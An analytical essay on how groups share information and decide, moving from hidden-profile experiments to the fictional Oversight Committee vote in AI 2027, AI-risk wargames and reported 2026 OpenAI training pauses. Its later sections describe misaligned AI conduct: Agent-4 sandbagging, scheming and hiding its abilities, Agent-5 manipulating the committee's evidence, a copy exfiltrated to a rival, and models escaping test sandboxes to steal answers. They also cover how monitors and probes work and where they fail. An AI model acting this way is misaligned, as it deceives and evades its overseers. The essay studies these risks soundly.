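Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, found a similar gap when groups of five chose a city for a sporting event. In 60 percent of the groups that had no help, members mentioned enough facts for a simple count of good and bad points to favour the best city. Only 31 percent of the groups chose it. Getting people to say more may therefore not be enough to change the decision.

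### The devil's advocate

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that an assigned devil's advocate could make the rest of a group take the opposing case seriously. She compared the assigned role with genuine dissent in two experiments, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first experiment, people sat at a table divided by partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They thought they were exchanging messages with three others, but the experimenters had written all the replies. Every participant favoured compensation below $150,000. In some groups, one of the supposed members argued for a much larger sum. He made the same arguments whether he believed in it or the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate.

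After facing a genuine dissenter, people listed more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate came up with more reasons for the view they already held.

The second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether a better version of the role would work. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with the experimenters' accomplice typing the same scripted objections each time. The accomplice was either a genuine dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the script, and one known to agree with it. Only the genuine dissenter led people to think of more and better solutions.

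The accomplice who was known to hold the view he argued differed from the genuine dissenter only in having been asked to argue it. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a part because they cannot persuade him to change his position, and because the role takes no courage. If so, a chair who appoints a real doubter as devil's advocate may weaken the doubter's objections. President Johnson may have weakened Bill Moyers's objections in a similar way by greeting him as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing."

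Nemeth, however, measured thoughts and solutions, not whether groups chose correctly. Other researchers have found that a devil's advocate improves decisions. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, in which people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) found the same for groups facing a hidden profile, but warned that the benefit might shrink if the facts were harder to uncover.

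Appointing a devil's advocate is probably better than having no opposition, but worse than including someone who really disagrees. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, compared the two methods with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups agreed at the start and others were divided, and some of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option, partly by making members less confident.

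### Genuine dissenters

The best evidence that dissent improves decisions comes from *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006). They asked 135 groups of three students to choose one of four applicants for an airline pilot job. The best applicant had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. In the groups with a hidden profile, each member saw three good and three bad points for the best applicant, and four good and two bad for each of the others.

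The experimenters asked each student for a private preference and then put the groups together, so the dissenters believed what they said.

| Members at the start | Groups that chose correctly |
|---|---|
| All had the full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| All preferred the same wrong applicant | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, but nobody preferred the best applicant | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred the best applicant | 26 of 42 (62%) |

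Dissent helped even when every member was wrong, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that a correct dissenter helped. If dissent made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between 7 and 26 percent would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time.

Divided groups talked for an average of 26 minutes and mentioned 71 percent of the facts, while groups that agreed at the start talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54 percent. In one group that agreed, the members told one another whom they preferred and chose him without mentioning any facts. Groups in which one member disagreed with the other two did as well as groups split three ways.

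Stasser and Titus had also expected disagreement to help, but their divided groups chose the right candidate only 12 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for groups whose information all pointed to the same wrong candidate. They tried to create disagreement by giving members different facts, but the students did not always form the intended preferences. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues avoided this problem by using preferences their students had already stated.

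This is a reason to include people who already disagree on a crisis committee, even if none of them seems to have the right answer. Llewellyn Thompson was especially useful on 27 October 1962 because he both disagreed and knew more about the Soviets than the others did. But dissenters have to speak up, as Schlesinger mostly failed to do in 1961. A group's norms can make this easier. In one experiment that Nicholson's team review, groups that valued critical thinking solved a hidden profile more often than groups that valued consensus.

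### Should the leader speak last?

A leader who speaks last gives the others less reason to adapt their advice to his opinion. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that groups with a directive leader search for information in a more one-sided way. But the best evidence suggests that all members, not only the leader, should hold back their preferences at first.

In experiments that Nicholson and colleagues describe, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt gave some people invented information about the other members' preferences. Of these people, 28 percent solved the hidden profile, compared with 61 percent of those given no such information. Learning others' preferences lowered performance even when one of those preferences was correct. Among face-to-face groups, 40 percent chose correctly when members exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7 percent when they started with preferences.

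This is consistent with the finding that disagreement helps, because groups can benefit from disagreement without announcing it first. When members begin by stating their preferences, they tend to negotiate over them instead of examining the facts. A chair can choose members who disagree and ask them all to explain what they know before saying what they want to do.

Speaking last also works only if the others do not already know what the leader thinks. The Joint Chiefs already knew Kennedy's view when they met him on 19 October 1962.

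### Subgroups

Smaller groups may waste less time on shared facts, but splitting a committee can also separate facts that matter only in combination. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives an example in which all three members know three facts for option B and one for option A, and each also knows one fact for A that the others don't. If two of them meet without the third, they have only three facts for each option. All three have to pool their information to see that there are four facts for A and three for B.

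In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues tested an idea similar to Kennedy's working groups of 19 October 1962. They assigned each member of a three-person group to argue for a different candidate. The groups discussed more facts, both shared and unshared, but did not make better decisions. However, their members had to argue for a candidate and then help choose one, whereas Kennedy could listen to both sides before deciding. The experiment therefore does not show that his working groups were useless.

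### Written estimates and written facts

Written estimates made before discussion can expose disagreement and improve a forecast, but combining people's conclusions cannot recover facts that they left out.

*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a criminal suspect. All three know the same two pieces of evidence against him, and each knows a different piece in his favour. Each person therefore thinks the suspect is guilty. Any method that treats their verdicts as independent will convict him, although there are three pieces of evidence in his favour and only two against.

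A chair should therefore ask for the facts behind an estimate as well as the number. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* reports that people are more likely to mention unshared facts if they try to recall what they know ahead of a meeting. But private recall isn't enough. Before their discussion, the students in the 1985 experiment wrote down everything they could remember, and most of their groups still chose badly.

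These findings suggest that members of a meeting should circulate their facts, read one another's, and only then write down their estimates and preferences. The experiments tested parts of this sequence but not all of it together.

Nicholson's review reports that telling members who knows what and making them rank all the options also improved both the exchange of facts and the decision. Nicholson's own experiments tested a method similar to a premortem, in which a group imagines that its plan has failed and explains why. After deciding whom to hire, groups imagined that the decision had gone badly wrong and looked for reasons. This also improved the exchange of facts and the decision.

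### AI in human groups

Alsobay and colleagues recently tested whether an AI system can help groups solve hidden profiles. In one part of the experiment on choosing a city, OpenAI's GPT-4o encouraged quiet members and kept track of the arguments. Groups with this help mentioned about three more of the 30 facts, but 23 percent chose the best city, compared with 31 percent of groups without help. That difference was small enough to be due to chance. Of the groups with a human facilitator, 30 percent chose the best city.

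Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had more success with the later model GPT-5. They gave 138 groups of three a hiring problem, and counted a group as correct only if all its members chose the best candidate. GPT-5, which was not given the right answer, summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and played devil's advocate when a group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. Without AI, 15 of 46 groups were correct (33 percent), compared with 26 of 46 groups with it (57 percent). The result was the same whether the AI wrote to the whole group or privately to each member.

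The experiment does not isolate the effect of the devil's advocate, because the AI also did two other things. The task was also easier in one respect, because each member's facts pointed to a different candidate and so the groups tended to start with some disagreement. In the groups choosing a city, every member's facts favoured the same wrong city. Neither experiment compared the AI with a genuine dissenter.

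### Costs in a crisis

Experimenters have measured only a few of the drawbacks of these methods. In the table, the figure for discussion time and the findings about devil's advocates come from experiments. The other entries are likely drawbacks in a government crisis.

| Method | Time | Leaks | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | Longer planning than with a rival proposal | No extra people | More personal friction |
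| Genuine dissenter | About ten more minutes for a group of three | An outsider must learn the secret | Colleagues may punish the dissenter later |
| Leader speaks last | Slower guidance for the others | No extra people | Members may compete to guess his view |
| Subgroups | Hours to prepare and compare proposals | More drafts and staff | Members may defend their own group's plan |
| Written facts and estimates | Time to write and read them | Papers can leak | Members may fear blame if they are wrong |
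| AI facilitator | Little extra time | The system must read the discussion | Members may resent interruptions |

The finding about friction comes from *Uncovering hidden profiles*, which warns that friction could make a good decision harder to carry out. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared a devil's advocate with dialectical inquiry, in which someone also presents a counterproposal. Among the 25 groups, those with a devil's advocate worked from better assumptions but took longer to produce a plan.

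Kennedy had most of a week before he announced the blockade, so he could have spared another half hour for discussion. Secrecy was a more serious constraint. A committee that hands out facts in writing can reduce the risk of leaks by collecting the papers at the end of the meeting, as the planners did in 1961, but every member needs time to read them in the room.

### Do these results apply to senior officials?

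Most of the experiments used students or online volunteers who had no stake in the outcome and would never work together again. Some differences probably make hidden profiles easier for officials to solve. Officials can consult papers and staff, while the students choosing a pilot had to rely on memory. Officials also know that the heads of intelligence and the navy have different information, and knowing who holds which facts helps groups share them.

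Familiarity among members may also help. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify the culprit in a criminal case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew one another did best when members had different clues. Experiments with strangers may therefore overstate the problem among colleagues.

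Students also usually know that the experimenters have a correct answer, whereas officials deciding whether to bomb Cuba could not expect proof that they were right. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Stasser and Stewart (1992) found that groups used unshared clues better when they believed they had enough evidence to solve a murder than when they thought they could only make a judgement. The officials also had to justify their advice, and Frey and Schulz-Hardt report that pressure to justify a decision makes the search for information more one-sided when the decision could prove objectively wrong.

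The 2002 experiment, which used employees and managers, provides some evidence that the difference between genuine and assigned dissent is not limited to students. Klocke (2007) also cites a study of historical cases in which top management teams that were more open to outside information made better decisions, although hindsight could have affected the ratings. In government, Córdova and colleagues point to the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, which found that several agencies had clues to the plot but that restrictions on sharing information kept any one agency from seeing the full picture. Those agencies were not members of one small committee, but the same restrictions can keep officials from sharing information in a committee meeting.

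The evidence gives good reason to expect officials to overlook unshared facts, but the percentages from the experiments cannot predict how often. No method of sharing facts can reveal something that nobody in the room knows, such as how many tactical nuclear weapons the Soviets had in Cuba.

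## The Oversight Committee in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is a detailed story by five authors about how artificial intelligence might come to outperform people at every mental task within a few years. Vice President JD Vance has read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The story leads up to a vote by a ten-person crisis committee, the Oversight Committee, on whether a company should keep using an AI system that may be working against it. The committee is fictional, so its choices are not evidence of how real people would behave. But the scenario gives the arguments on each side and describes what follows from either vote, so readers can examine the decision closely.

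Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. He developed the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. They meant it as a prediction, not a recommendation, and wanted it to be concrete enough for others to dispute. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they tried to get the main points right but had to fill in many details that were each unlikely. For example, he put the chance that AI systems would have the goals they have in the story at perhaps 10 or 20 percent. A committee exactly like the one in the scenario is presumably another unlikely detail.

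### How the dates have changed

When the scenario appeared, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI of this kind, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They later pushed their dates back, then brought them forward. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. The scenario had also predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, but AI Futures Project noted that this had apparently not happened.

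In November 2026, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger change. All of them expect a superhuman AI researcher, the kind of system the committee votes on, to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They had just learned that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. They calculate that the part of this speed-up that comes from AI itself is five months ahead of the scenario.

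In some other scenarios, no committee may ever face this choice. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five possible paths, including ones in which AI's abilities level off.

### The evidence against Agent-4

By September 2027 in the story, the leading American AI company, OpenBrain, has a system called Agent-4 that is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times the speed of human thought, and its scientists can barely follow the work. Agent-4 also handles much of the company's daily business, including computer security. An older, weaker system, Agent-3, monitors Agent-4.

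AI 2027 tells the reader that Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mainly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and outside a narrow area the training could not distinguish honest claims from claims that only looked honest. Agent-4 knows that its goals differ from OpenBrain's, and it plans to build a successor that will serve Agent-4 instead of the company.

OpenBrain's staff cannot check this directly, but they have three findings from their alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

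| Finding | Why it is worrying | Why it is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random "noise" to it | It may have been doing those tasks badly on purpose | Unexplained oddities are common in AI research |
| Probes, which detect patterns in a system's internal activity, pick up thoughts about deception and AI takeover | Some of these thoughts have nothing to do with the task at hand | Probes give false alarms |
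| Test models that researchers deliberately made misaligned stay misaligned through safety training | The company's methods would probably neither cure nor reveal the problem in Agent-4 | It does not show that Agent-4 has the problem |

Any one of these could have an innocent explanation, but together they suggest that Agent-4 is working against the company. The alignment researchers circulate a memo. They want to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a system that people can understand, even if it is less capable. The company's leaders are interested but consider the evidence circumstantial. They also worry about DeepCent, a Chinese rival that stole one of OpenBrain's earlier models and is now only two months behind.

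### Why the government creates the committee

In October someone leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. White House officials, already unnerved by the speed of AI progress, worry that Agent-4 may be misaligned, that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful and that AI is taking people's jobs.

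In AI 2027, the government expands its contract with OpenBrain to set up the Oversight Committee, on which several government employees sit alongside the company's leaders. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs off after employees protest. It then announces that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has now established the oversight the company needed.

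A committee set up to restrain a company and reassure the public is not necessarily good at judging technical evidence. OpenBrain's leaders vote on the future of their own project. The researchers who found the warning signs brief the committee, but AI 2027 never mentions them having a seat on it. The members' divided loyalties do at least make hasty agreement unlikely, as Hermann and Hermann would expect, and this committee splits.

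### The arguments before the committee

The concerned researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on a system that may be misaligned. They warn that if the company keeps trusting it, there is "a serious chance of AI takeover".

Less worried researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive. Some people in the company also argue that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm in a secure data centre with Agent-3 watching it. This argument is not very reassuring, because Agent-4 is much more intelligent than Agent-3 and runs the security.

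They also argue that a slowdown would give up America's lead over China unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably by military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme and unlikely to them.

But officials in the story already know of another way to protect the lead. In August the White House drew up a plan to take computing power from other American AI companies and give it to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent, compared with DeepCent's 10 percent. A treaty may also be less far-fetched than the executives think, because China approached American diplomats about arms control that summer, without success, and has just joined the public calls for a pause. *AI 2027* does not show anyone raising these points with the committee, which may therefore be voting on too few options, the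 first defect on Janis's list.

The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 would get more safety training and more sophisticated monitoring while OpenBrain continued at almost full speed. The third finding in the table counts directly against this plan. If safety training does not fix misaligned test models and the company cannot tell that the training has failed, more training and monitoring may make Agent-4 look safer without making it safer.

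Suppose the committee thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Agent-4 will still be misaligned after the extra training. If the training works, the warning signs will certainly disappear. If it fails, they will still disappear 90 percent of the time, because Agent-4 will have learned to hide its intentions better. Once the signs have gone, the chance that it is still misaligned is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47 percent

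The clean results should hardly change anyone's mind. Before accepting the compromise, the committee could have asked what the researchers would expect to see if the training failed.

### The two endings

In one ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. The first ending was written first because it seemed the most plausible. The second, written later, branches from the same point, and humans stay in control. AI 2027 presents slowing down as the better choice but does not endorse everything the characters do afterwards.

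| | After the vote to continue | After the vote to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | Keeps working, more cautiously | Works under closer watch until the company shuts it down |
| Response to the warning signs | Some retraining and a change to its written rules | A long investigation with outside researchers |
| Next system | Agent-5, which Agent-4 designs to protect its own interests | Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read |
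| Lead over DeepCent | Grows to three months | Disappears by December 2027, then slowly returns |
| Result | AI kills almost everyone in 2030 | Humans survive, and a very small group controls the AI |

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain does roughly what the chief executive suggested. The quick fixes make the warning signs go away, and the company's leaders are easily convinced that the danger has passed. The alignment researchers grow more suspicious and keep writing urgent memos, which the company ignores.

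By November OpenBrain is using Agent-5, which understands what kind of evidence would make the committee stop the project and ensures that none appears. It also produces evidence that encourages the committee to give it more freedom. The members are easy to persuade because they have already decided that things are probably fine, and nothing bad has happened since. But a misaligned system waiting for a safe moment to act would also cause no trouble until then. When China offers large concessions in return for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees.

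After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain at first keeps Agent-4 running but locks the shared memory that its copies use to communicate. The copies then have to send one another messages in English, which weaker AI systems can read. The company also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who take saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them and ask each the same questions about its research. Because the versions cannot agree on a story, they tell contradictory lies. The researchers work out that Agent-4 has largely learned how to interpret the inner workings of AI systems and has been hiding this so that it could make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain's leaders finally have enough evidence to shut it down, although Kokotajlo and colleagues remark in a note that most people would have needed far less.

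AI 2027 says that the newcomers multiply the project's expertise by five and reduce groupthink. The claim about groupthink is harder to accept than the one about expertise. OpenBrain had only about ten experienced alignment researchers with access to Agent-4, and people from this small group had raised the alarm, so the group had not convinced itself that all was well. The executives and officials on the committee most needed an outside opinion, but the newcomers join the research team instead. They may still help the committee indirectly by giving it better evidence. However, they arrive at the same time as the lock on the shared memory and the separate questioning, either of which might have exposed Agent-4 without them.

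The members who wanted to continue turn out to be right that OpenBrain would otherwise lose its lead. Agent-4 could speed up AI research 70-fold, while Safer-1 speeds it up only 20-fold at first, so DeepCent catches up. OpenBrain regains its lead because the President carries out the plan to give it other companies' computing power.

In this ending, the committee also grows to include five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, one of them the President. The full committee has to approve any change to the rules that AI systems follow. Members can read records of everyone's conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly use it to plot against the others. These precautions are sensible, but they protect the members from one another more than the public from the committee. In *AI 2027* some of the people in charge fantasise about taking over the world, and during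 the 2028 election a candidate objects that an unelected committee controls the AI.

### What the authors leave out

AI 2027 does not say how each of the ten committee members voted or how many of them were government officials. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the company's leaders outvoted the government, the government outvoted the company, or both sides split. The vote is 6–4 in both endings, for slowing down in one and against it in the other, so only two members would have to switch sides to change the result. AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment, but the same pressure and evidence exist in the other ending, so it is unclear why the votes differ.

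Nobody in the story gives a probability either. "A serious chance" of takeover could mean 5 percent to one member and 50 percent to another, much as "a fair chance" of success hid disagreement before the Bay of Pigs. To compare the two dangers, the members would also need to estimate how likely DeepCent is to overtake them and how bad that would be. Two members could agree about Agent-4 and still vote differently, or vote the same way for incompatible reasons.

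The authors also say nothing about procedure, including who chairs the meeting, whether members vote secretly and what happens if they tie. The last omission matters for a committee of ten. If each member were equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others, the chance of a 5–5 tie would be

252 / 1,024 ≈ 25 percent

A tie would keep Agent-4 running if the committee needed a majority to stop it, but would shut it down if the committee needed a majority to continue. Whoever wrote the rule could therefore decide a tied vote without casting one. The committee also doesn't set a date for reviewing its decision or say what new evidence would reverse it. After a vote to continue, the company would therefore not have to listen to the worried researchers again.

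AI 2027 covers a great deal else and does not need to describe the committee's meetings in detail, but a real committee would have to settle these matters, preferably before it had to vote.

### Would Agent-4 let itself be restrained?

The most serious objection to the slowdown ending is that a system as capable as Agent-4 would anticipate the restrictions and act before they were imposed. Agent-4 runs the company's security and has good reason to expect restrictions once the memo is circulating. Yet it lets the company lock Agent-4's shared memory, question its earlier versions and finally shut it down.

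One author had considered this objection before publication and called it the best the team had received. He replied that Agent-4 might be much better at research than at office politics, and that any open resistance would risk exposing it. The committee might also make its decision out of Agent-4's sight and carry it out before the system could react. If Agent-4 could talk people out of restricting it, the scenario would follow its other ending. On this view, the objection makes the slowdown less likely but does not undermine the rest of the scenario.

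The reply about secrecy is the least convincing, because OpenBrain would have to plan and test the lock on computers that Agent-4 protects. AI 2027 concedes in a note that Agent-4's scheming might very plausibly never come to light, in which case no committee would meet. Even in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain uses Agent-4's help to train Safer-1, since unaided humans would struggle to keep up.

Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors tried for some time to write a version of this ending that would go well even if two or three months were too short to make AI safe. They could not make it realistic, because it required too much international cooperation. He said they would all agree that the characters in the published version could not be very confident of success.

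The characters face much the same choice again in April 2028, when OpenBrain develops a far more intelligent system called Safer-4. The researchers disagree about whether it is aligned, and AI systems have written most of the tests and the safety argument. Some staff beg for more time, but DeepCent is close behind and the company goes ahead. Safer-4 turns out to be aligned. The happy ending therefore depends on this second gamble as well as on the committee's vote in October, and the company takes the gamble for almost the same reason that the losing side gave in that vote.

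### Similar choices in other scenarios

In early 2026, researchers working with the AI 2027 team published a variation on the story in which OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, each only a month behind. In this version, Agent-4 resists by arranging for a copy of itself to reach the Chinese company before OpenBrain restricts it.

The President, rather than a committee, decides whether to shut down Agent-4. He orders Agent-4 and a competitor's AI to examine each other. Human experts find the results ambiguous, but officials conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President has OpenBrain shut it down. That estimate is rough, but it is more than the ten members of the Oversight Committee had. An oversight committee appears only the following month.

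Competition in this version pushes companies to release systems too early, and one system causes four deaths in hospital. But it also gives the government a second advanced AI that can test Agent-4 and continue the work after the shutdown. In the original story, OpenBrain is so far ahead that no comparable American system could replace Agent-4. However, the President's order in this version comes too late to remove the danger, because copies of Agent-4 survive outside OpenBrain's control.

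The original story contains a second, less noticeable group that makes a similar choice. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent's leaders suspect that their own model is misaligned, but they fear falling further behind if they pause. They want a quick remedy that barely reduces performance. Hundreds of experts claim to have one, and the Chinese government orders the company to proceed. DeepCent has even less relevant expertise than OpenBrain had before its crisis, and it picks a method that "seems like it'll work to everyone present". The method fails, and AI 2027 blames wishful thinking. The episode looks more like groupthink than OpenBrain's divided vote does, although the story doesn't say whether anyone at the meeting had doubts and kept quiet.

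The AI Futures Project's own recommendation would have the decision made earlier and at a higher level. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes the American and Chinese governments acting together to delay superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every mental task) from 2030 to 2040.

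## Exercises and real pauses in AI training

Kokotajlo and colleagues had watched people play out similar crises before they wrote the fictional vote. AI 2027 drew on roughly 25 tabletop exercises, in which each player takes the part of someone who can influence AI development. Companies and governments have also started to face such choices in real life. OpenAI stopped some of its work three times in the summer and autumn of 2026.

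### The AI Futures Project's exercises

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI safety researcher Steven Adler describes a simulation with about a dozen players. Adler played the AI, others played the American President and the chief of staff, and one man represented the whole AI safety community. The organisers had picked people with experience in fields such as AI and national security, and a member of the AI 2027 team ran the game.

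In the exercise, AI improved at the speed given in AI 2027. Players had half an hour per round to deal with a few months of events, whereas Kennedy's advisers had most of a week for one decision.

Dice determined the AI's goals. Adler's roll gave him an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. It is hard to judge the players by how the game ends, because a reckless group may survive if the dice give the AI harmless goals, and a careful group may lose through a rival team's carelessness.

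The organisers also influence whether anyone slows down, because they decide what the main characters are like. One player reported opposite results from two games. In one, the American government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the player expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the worried and competent government while everyone else behaved as usual, and the AIs won easily. The player attributed the AIs' win partly to China's weaker bargaining position.

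Two games are too few to show that only the United States can arrange a pause. The first game also began with a President who already wanted one, whereas a real committee might spend most of its time arguing about whether to pause. A count of the groups that slowed down would mean little unless we also knew how many groups had a leader who already wanted a pause.

The games may also make stopping look easier than it would be. Adler points out that his plans were probably worse than anything a superintelligent AI would think of. When a critic suggested ways Agent-4 could have prevented the slowdown in AI 2027, one of the scenario's authors replied that none of them had come up in the team's games, perhaps because the players lacked imagination.

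### Intelligence Rising and government exercises

In Intelligence Rising, an older game about competition in AI, teams represent countries, such as the United States and China, and companies, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what facilitators noticed in 43 games over four years. Races between the teams tended to be destabilising. Players often reached international agreements, but had trouble making them robust.

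The paper covers a good number of games, 43, but it relies on the facilitators' experience, so it is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. Facilitators who run a game to teach people about the dangers of racing may best remember the sessions in which racing went badly. People who spend a day playing a game about AI risk are probably also more worried about it than the average minister or chief executive.

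Exercises for government officials partly avoid this last problem. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members in a simulated crisis involving AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an American exercise in which players acting as a committee of the President's top security advisers had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players found that they first needed to establish who was behind the attack.

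These groups are about the size of the ExComm and have a similar job, but they respond to an attack that has already happened. The choice about Agent-4 is hard because the people making it would have to give up a valuable project of their own based on a suspicion, and nobody in these groups has to do that.

Wargames can also show how far teams escalate a conflict. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compares two versions of a wargame about a crisis over Taiwan, one with people playing the American National Security Council and one with an AI system in that role. The human council signalled that it was ready to act aggressively, and the team playing China backed down. When the AI council signalled that it aimed to minimise confrontation, the team playing China attacked Kinmen and Matsu, Taiwanese-held island groups near the Chinese coast, to prepare for an invasion.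 The AI also did not answer some of the questions people asked it.

The Institute thinks the different signals influenced the Chinese team, but allows that other factors may have too. The outcomes could also have differed by chance. If the Chinese team had been equally likely to attack or back down in each game, the two games would have ended differently half the time. To test whether discussion makes a council more willing to escalate, an experimenter would need many teams and would have to record each member's private view beforehand, as Stoner did with his students.

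### July: the intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its new model GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype had broken out of an isolated test environment. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

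OpenAI shut down the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. It also stopped any run in its research clusters that let a frontier model execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

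OpenAI had already promised in its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy, to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the highest danger level, Critical, until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported that the intrusion might have met that condition. OpenAI did not confirm this. On 7 August it decided that a different model, Astra, might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity.

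### August: two weeks without some reinforcement learning

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI said that it slowed down because of the Hugging Face intrusion and the early evidence about Astra, and that it had used the time to strengthen and test its security and extend its monitoring.

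Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning remained on hold while smaller runs tested the safeguards and provided more evidence that the models were aligned. This restriction was more demanding than the two-week pause because it had no end date.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman explaining that the company had always promised to act if abilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Altman also told a journalist that the unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". A few days earlier Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, had said its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. Axios observed that both companies were taking precautions but "neither is stopping."

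OpenAI also introduced a rule that lets staff pause a training run without waiting for the company's leaders to meet. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that nothing is wrong, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the run. Staff therefore don't have to prove there is a problem before pausing, whereas the worried researchers in AI 2027 had to persuade a committee.

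The rule works only as well as the monitoring, which relies partly on reading what models write while they reason. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that this writing doesn't always reflect a model's real goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in their reasoning. The new system also inspects models' internal activity as a second source of evidence. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

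On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first model to do so, and described the safeguards for its release. OpenAI released Astra that month. The written rule allowed this because it requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI both wrote the safeguards and judged whether they were adequate, and it was rewriting the framework at the time.

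### September: a wider pause

On 20 September another research model got around the internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October.

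On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still working on the framework. Training resumed three days later.

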